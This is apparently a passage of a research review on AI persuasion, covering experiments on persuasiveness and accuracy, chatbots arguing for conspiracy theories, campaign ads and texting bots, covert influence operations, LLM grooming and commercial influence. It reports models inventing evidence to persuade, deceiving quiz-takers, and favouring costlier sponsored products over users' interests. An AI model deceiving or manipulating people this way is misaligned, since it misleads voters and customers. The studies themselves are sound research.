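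The results on imitation may differ because the models had different starting points. A model trained on conspiracy websites has a lot to learn about ordinary argument, whereas the open models in the levers study could already hold a conversation and had instructions on how to persuade. The pairs also came from the same collection as the arguments, so the last stage may have added little. The conspiracy-website study is also weaker evidence because the researchers did not preregister it and used fixed texts. Its personalised texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the results from live conversations. The study also did not measure accuracy.

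### Why a pile of facts persuades

In the levers study, the most effective prompts, training methods and models all produced more claims that a fact-checker could check. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

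One plausible reason is that each extra fact may raise a point the listener hasn't considered and can't immediately answer. She also can't check 25 claims in nine minutes, so an invented figure that sounds right may persuade her as much as a real one. The later contests with debaters fit this account, since AI lost its lead when it had to write short messages slowly.

But the researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and the prompts differed in other ways. With only eight prompts to compare, the correlation between number of claims and persuasion (0.76) has an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

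Newer models fit the pattern less well. When Chen and colleagues compared frontier models with campaign advertisements, they reused the instruction to argue with facts. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but Gemini 3's fell slightly and GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. The gains are small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates. GPT-5's fall is harder to dismiss, because the instruction had also reduced GPT-4.1's effect in the team's earlier experiment.

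They then had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Named sources and numbers had no detectable association with changes of opinion. The strongest positive association was with suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, which GPT-5 did unusually often when it had no special instructions. Rebutting the person and admitting trade-offs were both associated with smaller changes. The causation could be reversed, because a model may suggest signing a petition only once the person has started to agree. Still, these associations make it unlikely that adding facts always helps. If a model already argues well, telling it to concentrate on evidence may make it use a more effective strategy less.

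### What happened to accuracy

To check accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim from the models' messages, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers independently rated 198 of the messages, and their ratings agreed well with the AI's (a correlation of 0.84), but all 198 messages came from a single model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The threshold of 50 is also lenient, because a claim can be nearly half wrong and still count as accurate.

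Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate by this measure, but the more persuasive variants were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same change in instructions, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Newer models weren't more accurate either. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years earlier.

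The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive settings. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They averaged 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, across all conversations. That works out to about six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

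The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not rise. That increase in falsehoods was too small for the result to settle much. Across the other conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Together, the results suggest that the errors are a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts about rail fares or asylum policy may run out of facts it can state reliably and fill the gaps with guesses.

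### Arguing for something false

Most of the positions in the levers study were policy opinions, which a fact-checker can't mark right or wrong. Testing whether true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones requires claims that can be checked, such as the conspiracy theories Costello and colleagues used. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. Everyone's initial belief was between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale, so it had room to rise or fall.

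| Model and instructions | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
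| Gemini 3 Pro, free to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4, free to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. Participants did not seem to notice a problem. They rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and judged both about equally biased. In the experiment without safeguards, their trust in AI also rose more after a conversation that promoted a theory than after one that debunked it.

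Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for the truth also had a larger effect on what people would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points with any model. People seem to want more certainty before posting a claim than before partly believing it.

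Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI had probably given them false information. GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one in a new chat. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. These were close to the best conditions for a correction, because it came immediately and reached everyone who had been misled. A resident who has talked to the company's bot would probably receive neither the notice nor the rebuttal.

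GPT-5.2, the remaining model in the fourth experiment, mostly did not try to promote the theories. It tried in 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined in 15.6%. As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points among people whose chatbot was told to raise it. Only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. A developer can evidently build a capable model that behaves this way by default, but three other leading developers had not done so.

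Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief at least as much as Gemini and Grok did, though its rate of false claims was about half theirs. This is another sign that false claims didn't cause most of the persuasion, but the models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

#### Paid persuaders and a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A chat partner tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a reward for succeeding.

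| Chat partner | Correct answers when steered towards the truth | Correct answers when steered away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so Claude raised accuracy more than the humans did when it was truthful and lowered it more when it was deceptive. Whether truth had an advantage over deception depends on the measure. Deception had the larger effect in percentage points, lowering accuracy by 15.1 points while truthful persuasion raised it by 12.2. But there were fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil. Truth had a clear advantage as a share of the answers that could change, since Claude corrected a net 41% or so of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled a net 22% or so of those that would have been right. This is presumably because people already knew some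 of the answers.

That knowledge also helped them to recognise a bad adviser. Claude's lead over human persuaders in getting people to follow its advice began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. After people had confidently kept a right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same did not happen with human persuaders. In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 had a significant lead over the earlier human persuaders only when it was deceiving people.

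People can't learn to distrust an unreliable assistant if they never discover its errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test got 47% right with two options to choose from. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one. Voters don't get this feedback either, since nobody publishes the correct answer to a question like whether a county should cap a bottling plant's pumping.

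Without feedback, suspicion can lead people to discount accurate claims as well as false ones. In the experiment on economic misconceptions in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a short message implying that ChatGPT favoured the other party made its corrections 28% less effective. The model had been told to be truthful, so people were discounting accurate information.

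### Three ways to blur fact and opinion

Critics often object that language models blur the line between fact and motivated opinion. This objection could refer to any of three practices, and the experiments have measured some more thoroughly than others.

| Practice | What the company's bot might write | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | "No household well has run dry in years" | Direct: fact-checks of hundreds of thousands of claims |
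| True but selected claims | "The plant employs 140 people", with no mention of the wells | Indirect: persuasion that remains when most claims are accurate |
| Confident framing of an open question | "The cap would clearly do more harm than good" | Slight: counts of emphatic words and ratings of hedging |

The objection is well supported for false claims. Models instructed to persuade do present falsehoods as facts, and how often they do so depends heavily on their training and instructions.

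Selection is harder to measure, because rating each claim doesn't show which facts were left out. The closest test is the experiment in which GPT-4o had to use accurate arguments. Costello and colleagues found that, in conversations where the model did argue for the conspiracy theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it was free to invent evidence. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations from the first two experiments, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points. The researchers attribute this to true statements arranged to mislead. That inference is reasonable, but they didn't record which relevant facts the model left out, and some false claims remained.

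No experiment described here varied only which true facts people saw. *JANUS* measured how models select and arrange facts, but not how readers respond. Velez and colleagues did measure readers' responses, and found that a favourable account of social media moved opinions more than a balanced one. But the two accounts could have differed in selection, wording and accuracy all at once.

There is least evidence on confident framing. Liu and colleagues counted words such as "completely" and "totally", which Claude used more often than the human persuaders did. When they tested five features of the text together, only the density of these words accounted for a significant part of Claude's advantage. Yet DeepSeek used them even more and was less persuasive, so emphasis alone can't explain the advantage. Most of the quiz questions also had known answers, and stating a correct answer confidently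 doesn't hide any real uncertainty. Chen and colleagues' finding that admitting trade-offs went with smaller changes of opinion is more relevant, because it concerns policies on which people reasonably disagree. If the association is causal, training a model to persuade will also teach it to leave out such admissions.

The accuracy figures can't capture this practice because fact-checking deliberately excludes opinions. Costello and colleagues found about 35 claims in an average conversation but analysed only 12 or 13. Their rules excluded inferences, value judgements, vague generalities and claims irrelevant to the theory. They would probably have excluded "The cap would clearly do more harm than good". Any certificate that relied on fact-checks of this kind would have the same gap.

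### Does persuasion have to cost accuracy?

Several results suggest that a model doesn't have to be less accurate to be more persuasive. Among open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. And when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, its arguments against conspiracy theories were not detectably less persuasive.

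The cause of the 12.5-point drop in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o is unknown, because the researchers couldn't see how OpenAI's post-training of them differed. The other losses look like a result of what the training or the instructions favoured. The reward model chose replies by their predicted effect on opinion, with no penalty for error. A company that trained a model on sales or clicks alone would be setting it a similar target. The information prompt asked for high-quality facts, but it also asked for a lot of them, and the models supplied quantity at the expense of quality.

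The exception is when the conclusion itself is false. The accuracy instruction removed almost two thirds of GPT-4o's persuasive effect when it argued for conspiracy theories, so anyone promoting a false conclusion has a reason not to insist on accuracy.

None of these studies trained a model to be both persuasive and accurate, so the size of any trade-off between the two is unknown. The obvious method would be to subtract points from a reply for every false claim in it. However, that rule would not penalize the bottling company's bot for mentioning the jobs and leaving out the wells, or for any sentence that a fact-checker classed as opinion.

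## How do political campaigns and states use language models?

Unlike the researchers, who recruited listeners for their experiments, campaigns and governments have to find an audience. So far, they have used generative AI mostly for tasks other than conversation. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Much less effort went into chatbots that text voters. Covert operators working for states use language models to write articles, comments and progress reports for their bosses.

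### Advertisements

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising, has the most detailed count of AI-made campaign ads. Its staff followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and watched for AI visuals (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By May they had found 33 ads, with about $20 million in spending, and by early September 164 ads, with just under $80 million. By 11 October the count was 220 videos and more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

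These totals estimate what sponsors paid to show the ads, and sponsors would have had to buy airtime for conventional ads too. The full spending on an ad is counted even if AI supplied only one shot, such as a handshake that would once have come from a stock library. However, the researchers call their count an underestimate, because they often can't tell whether an ad used AI. Even $187 million is a modest part of total spending on political ads. In Senate races alone, the two sides spent about $463 million on ads in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

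Republican campaigns and allied groups accounted for 81% of the ads in the October count and 88% of the spending. Deck puts their final share of the ads at 90%. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to accept such ads because their leaders have supported the AI industry. Democrats also made AI ads. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a video for Representative Josh Gottheimer that put an AI-generated likeness of him in a boxing ring with Donald Trump.

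Other ads were closer to forgery than the boxing match, which nobody would mistake for a real event. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republican sponsors used AI to place opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed a lifelike James Talarico, the Democrat, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that Talarico never gave. The Republican Party's Senate committee made another ad in which a fake Talarico reads out social media posts that the real one had written. Like the bottling company's answer, this ad used at least some true material in a performance designed by an opponent.

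More than 70% of the videos in the October count did not disclose that AI had helped make them. The true share may be higher, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers. Labels can also be easy to miss. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* lists the Senate committee's ad as having no disclosure, but KEYT found the words "AI GENERATED" in small text in a corner for about three seconds, then in fainter and smaller text for more than a minute. If a reporter writing about disclosure could miss the label, many viewers probably did too.

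### Chatbots that text voters

A few companies sell campaigns texting chatbots that are much closer to what the experiments tested. A person usually writes and sends the first text message, and a language model takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Tom Carroll, who runs one of the companies, Convos, told NPR that its bots answer within 30 seconds in any language. Convos trains each bot on the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. The campaign also learns which questions and complaints come up most often.

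Most people ignore the first message. KSL reported that a Democratic-aligned group in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race hired Convos to message more than a million voters, which led to just over 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. Another company, Vector Political, told NPR in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Both companies had roughly one conversation for every hundred voters or texts. They reported these figures themselves and have no reason to understate them.

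At that reply rate, even a persuasive bot changes few votes. If one in ten of the Wisconsin conversations had switched a vote, the group would have gained about 1,000 votes from a million people, and that is an optimistic assumption for a contest between candidates. Its candidate, Chris Taylor, won by a large margin. The people who reply may also be supporters already, or people who enjoy arguing with a campaign. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that, outside experiments, it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

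Vector Political's Marty Santalucia told NPR that 10% to 20% of those who respond to the bot exchange ten or more texts with it, and that some people talk to it for hours. These conversations are longer than almost any in the survey experiments, and a volunteer could hardly give every such voter the same attention.

No one has a reliable count of the campaigns that use these bots, partly because clients don't want publicity. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached about half of its target of 100 by July 2026. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to send texts because he wanted voters to feel heard (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Other firms refuse to sell the service. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressives, told NPR that people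 can lead a chatbot into saying "pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

In April 2026, a Republican operative described AI agents that would phone voters to persuade them as a coming development, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). The same article describes strategists using AI to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war. In India's 2024 national elections, a company called Personaliz.ai had already worked with more than 30 politicians and made AI versions of candidates that interacted with voters on campaign websites, according to The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024).

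### The steps of a covert operation

Unlike a campaign bot, which speaks openly for a candidate, a covert operation hides who is behind it. Suppose the bottling company secretly hires a firm to turn residents against the groundwater measure. The firm first invents personas, perhaps a farmer, a nurse and a local journalist, each with a name, photograph and history. It then writes content for them, posts it on social media or offers it to newspapers, and has the personas like and answer one another's posts so that the cause looks popular. Finally, it reports to the company on how well this worked.

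Reports by the companies that make language models show that the models can now help with every step of an influence operation. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) reports that covert operators used Gemini for research, personas, writing and translation. Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of this use. Gemini made the operators faster but did not give them new abilities. Anthropic described an influence service for hire in April 2025. OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August 2026 and a report on two further operations, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, in October.

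| Operation | Apparent origin | What the operators used models for | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence service for hire (2025) | A commercial firm with several clients | Writing as more than 100 personas and choosing when each should like, share or comment | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no viral posts |
| International Burke Institute (2026) | Russia | Social media posts for a supposed expert group in Israel | Relatively small audiences |
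| Bogus Bylines (2026) | Iran | Articles and comments, many under the names of invented journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, with little reader response |
| Dark Clark (2026) | Russia | Running a front organisation, faking leaked documents and reporting to superiors | Fact-checks and official denials in Latin America |

According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6, and few score above 1 or 2. OpenAI gave the Bogus Bylines operation a 4 and Dark Clark a 5.

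Dark Clark was the most successful of the four, and it relied heavily on people. Its operators used an invented leader called Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, supposedly a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local staff who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees seem to have produced much of the published research. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russians used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses.

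Some of the operation's impact did come from forgery. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. Johnson reports that the government had to deny this. The denial shows that the rumour had spread far enough to worry officials, but not how many people believed it or changed their politics.

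An operation's effects are even harder to find when it promotes a view that is already popular. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that posted comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. In a Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites, 70% of Americans opposed building data centers in their area, so the effect of a few more comments on that side would be difficult to detect.

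These reports can't show how common covert operations are. Each company sees only what happens on its own models, and an operator can download an open model and run it unmonitored. The operations that companies catch may also be the careless ones. Low ratings are therefore better evidence about typical amateurs than about the most capable states.

### Groups of AI personas

The influence service that Anthropic found is an early version of what researchers now call an AI swarm. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned about swarms in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science* in January 2026. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal and adapt to how people respond, with little human supervision. A swarm can also operate on several platforms at once.

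In a swarm, each persona would have its own style and remember what it had said. Forty fake residents could spend a year discussing school buses and football in the county's online groups. When the groundwater measure came up, some would oppose it, one would pretend to be undecided and let another convince him, and all would shift towards whichever argument got the best response.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People often judge what is normal or sensible by how many others seem to agree, so a view that seems to come from forty neighbours looks better supported than one from a single advertisement. The eight-week field experiment doesn't show whether false consensus would persuade people, because all its passing mentions came from one assistant.

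The article warns about what current systems could do, but it does not document a complete swarm that changed an election. The nearest case, reported by Anthropic, had human operators and clients who set its political aims, and its personas favoured steady contact over viral posts. New accounts also have few followers, however well they write. The article's proposed defences include continuous monitoring for unusual coordination, ways to prove that an account belongs to a real person, and an independent observatory to share evidence. Monitoring may detect a pattern even when accounts write differently, for example if forty of them become interested in groundwater in the same week.

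### Writing for the chatbot

Campaigns can also reach voters through assistants they don't control. In 2026, a voter in Los Angeles asked Claude how to stop a Republican candidate for mayor from getting through the primary. Claude linked to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Direct requests for voting advice are a tiny share of conversations. Even so, some campaigns now use a product called Campsight to monitor what ChatGPT and Google's AI write about their candidates, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026).

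Candidates can openly influence these answers through their own websites. According to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*, researchers who compared chatbot answers about Georgia's Senate race found that the chatbots kept citing Senator Jon Ossoff's website because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. Voters may then read Ossoff's arguments for his candidacy as if they came from a neutral assistant.

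A covert approach is to fill the web with propaganda that chatbots then pick up, either because developers train models on huge collections of web pages or because many chatbots search the web before answering. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because few people visit the sites, the researchers suggested that the articles might be meant for AI models, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

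Two studies from 2025 reached very different conclusions about whether it works. In March, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it asked a neutral question, then a question that assumed the claim was true, and finally requested content promoting it. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% avoided the question. In August, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed.

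Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had spread, and two of its three phrasings pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. Its 33% figure is therefore closer to a stress-test result than to the risk an ordinary user faces. Alyukov and colleagues asked less adversarial questions, but they tested only four chatbots, and developers have since replaced those models.

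In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. These citations aren't necessarily errors, because a chatbot may cite a state outlet to report what the Russian government claims.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the failures they did find to data voids, topics on which the web has little reliable material. When a question concerned an obscure rumour that only the Pravda sites had covered, a chatbot had little else to cite. The network is therefore unlikely to have changed chatbots' answers about the war in general, which thousands of reputable outlets cover. Answers about the groundwater measure may be easier to influence, because perhaps a dozen pages on the web discuss it and the bottling company could easily write another dozen, with clear headings and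 every sentence true.

### Cheaper campaigns or more effective ones?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that AI lowers the cost of producing political messages. In February 2026, the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, released three AI-generated ads against the state's governor (The Express Tribune, 2026). Few local committees could have paid actors and a film crew to make them. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues found a similar effect at a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using a language model to rewrite other outlets' articles, it published more and covered a wider range of subjects, while readers found the articles about as persuasive as before.

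Getting attention has not become easier to the same extent. Sponsors still had to pay to show their ads, about 99 in 100 people did not take up a conversation with a texting bot, and the Iranian articles drew few comments even after real outlets printed them. People who already have a large audience hardly need AI. During the 2024 campaign, Trump repeatedly and falsely claimed that Democrats were bringing in illegal immigrants to vote. By October, more than half of Americans were concerned about noncitizens voting, according to PolitiFact.

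Two uses seem to do more than save money. A convincing fake recording of a named official can force a government to respond within hours, and a bot can talk privately with every voter who wants to, which no campaign had enough staff to do before. No one has yet measured a change in an election result from either use, though a small change would be hard to detect.

Lower costs may matter most in contests that used to be too small to justify the spending. A company fighting a county ballot measure could now afford a video, a texting bot, a few dozen personas and a set of web pages written for chatbots. Threat researchers at OpenAI and reporters at national newspapers would be unlikely to notice the campaign.

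## How do companies use language models to sell?

Like a political campaign, a company can buy ads or publish web pages that chatbots pick up. It can also run the chatbot itself. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

Suppose the resident in the groundwater example needs a filter for her well and asks an assistant which one to buy. A filter company could influence the reply in five ways.

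| Route | What the filter company does | What the resident sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ad beside the answer | Pays the assistant's owner to show an ad | A separate box with a "Sponsored" label |
| Sponsored content inside the answer | Pays the owner to have the model recommend the filter in its own words | A recommendation, perhaps with a label |
| System prompt | Runs a shopping assistant and instructs it to favour the filter | A recommendation |
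| Content written for models | Publishes pages that assistants are likely to find and cite | An answer with a link to the company's site |
| Shopping agent | Words its product listing to appeal to the agent that shops for her | A shortlist, or a finished purchase |

### What the main assistants do

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 to adults in the US on the free tier or Go, a low-cost subscription. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)). By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

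In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, that they are labeled and appear apart from the reply, and that advertisers never see anyone's chats. People can avoid ads by paying for a higher tier or by accepting fewer free messages a day.

ChatGPT's ad system reads the conversation and turns it into search queries and numerical representations to look for matching ads, while a specially trained language model also nominates candidates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The system then runs an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). The ad system runs separately from the system that writes the reply, so a fault in the ad service doesn't delay the answer.

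This design fits OpenAI's promise that conversations can influence ads but ads can't influence conversations. But it doesn't rule out a slower influence through training. A company that earns more when people shop has a reason to train its model to answer a question about cloudy water with a list of products, even if no advertiser can affect any particular answer. There is no evidence here that OpenAI does this, and it would be hard for an outsider to check.

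OpenAI has also changed its rules on what may be advertised. At launch, it kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four rule changes since March. In October the company introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

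Other companies have made different choices. Qiu and Mei (2026) compiled these companies' official positions as of May 2026 in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

| Assistant | Advertising or shopping feature | Company's stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a message linking them to the conversation | Ads are separate from the answer |
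| Google AI Overviews (summaries in search results) | Ads above, below and, in some countries, within the overview | Ads go through Google's existing auctions |
| Meta AI | Help with finding products | Chats may be used to target ads on Meta's platforms; no paid placement in chats disclosed |
| Perplexity | Product cards and a way to buy directly | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among the products |
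| Claude | None | No ads, no influence from advertisers and no unsolicited product placements |

Qiu and Mei found no public documentation of a working system that auctions advertising space inside generated text. Researchers have designed several such systems, including some in which advertisers bid to influence individual words. For now, the large assistants publicly commit to the most visible form of advertising, at least for the ads they sell themselves.

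### Routes without a label

A business that builds its own shopping assistant on one of these models doesn't have to follow the same policy and can put its preference in the system prompt. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models respond when the company's interest conflicts with the user's. In one test, the prompt gently encouraged the model to favour a sponsored flight that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. In another test, GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored options 94% of the time.

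Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which revisits this work, reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. The table presumably works by putting the two prices side by side. It wouldn't help if the assistant left out the cheaper product, and a shopper who doesn't suspect anything has no reason to ask for a table.

Content written for models can influence an assistant's answers without any payment to the assistant's owner. Marketers call the practice generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting pages to rank well in search results. Search Engine Journal, which published Osmundson's article, advertises a webinar that teaches sellers to rewrite product descriptions and make their pages readable to AI. Much of this is harmless. A clear list of the contaminants a filter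 removes, for example, helps buyers as well as the seller. But an assistant could repeat the filter company's sales copy even if its owner keeps the promise that advertisers don't influence answers.

A shopping agent finds products by calling tools, which are programs that return search results or prices, and the buyer may see only its final choice. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that put ads into the tool results the agent reads. Sellers can also influence agents through ordinary listings. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which a product's position on the page and endorsements from the platform affected an agent's choice, and rewording a description changed a product's market share. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity have built ways to buy through an assistant, so this influence could affect what people buy.

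Qiu and Mei propose a measure that covers all these routes. For a given user and situation, commercial influence is the probability that the assistant recommends a product when someone has intervened, minus the probability when nobody has. If an assistant would recommend the company's filter to 20% of people with the resident's question, and a new system prompt raises that to 35%, the influence is 15 percentage points. The operator can run both versions of the assistant to measure this, but the resident sees only one answer, from the version with the intervention.

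### Training on sales

A seller can also slant a model without telling it to say anything misleading. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, argued that training a model on sales or clicks would probably produce falsehoods that nobody had asked for. They described a loop, which for the filter company would go like this:

1. The model writes several different pitches for the filter.
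2. The company shows them to visitors and records who buys.
3. Training rewards the pitches that sold, so the model becomes more likely to write similar ones.
4. The updated model writes new pitches, and the loop starts again.

Suppose one pitch makes the untested claim that the filter removes lead. Visitors can't check this, and some who worry about lead buy the filter. The next version of the model mentions lead more often. After many rounds, it may do so in nearly every pitch.

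A company that wants sales can end up with a model that makes false claims, without anyone deciding to lie. The model only has to produce plausible claims and learn which kinds get rewarded, which it can do without understanding truth. Evans and colleagues expected that the model's owner would usually notice the falsehoods eventually, but might have little incentive to remove them while sales were good.

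The argument depends on buyers failing to punish false claims, but they will punish some of them. If the model writes that the filter fits any tap and it doesn't, people will return it, and a company that counts returns as failures will train the model to stop making that claim. But few buyers will ever test whether the filter removes lead from their water. The loop should therefore do the most damage with claims that customers can't check even after buying the product.

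#### The test in "Moloch's Bargain"

El and Zou (2025) simulated this loop in *Moloch's Bargain*. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for a candidate and writing social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personal profiles, gave their thoughts and picked a favourite. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the winning message.

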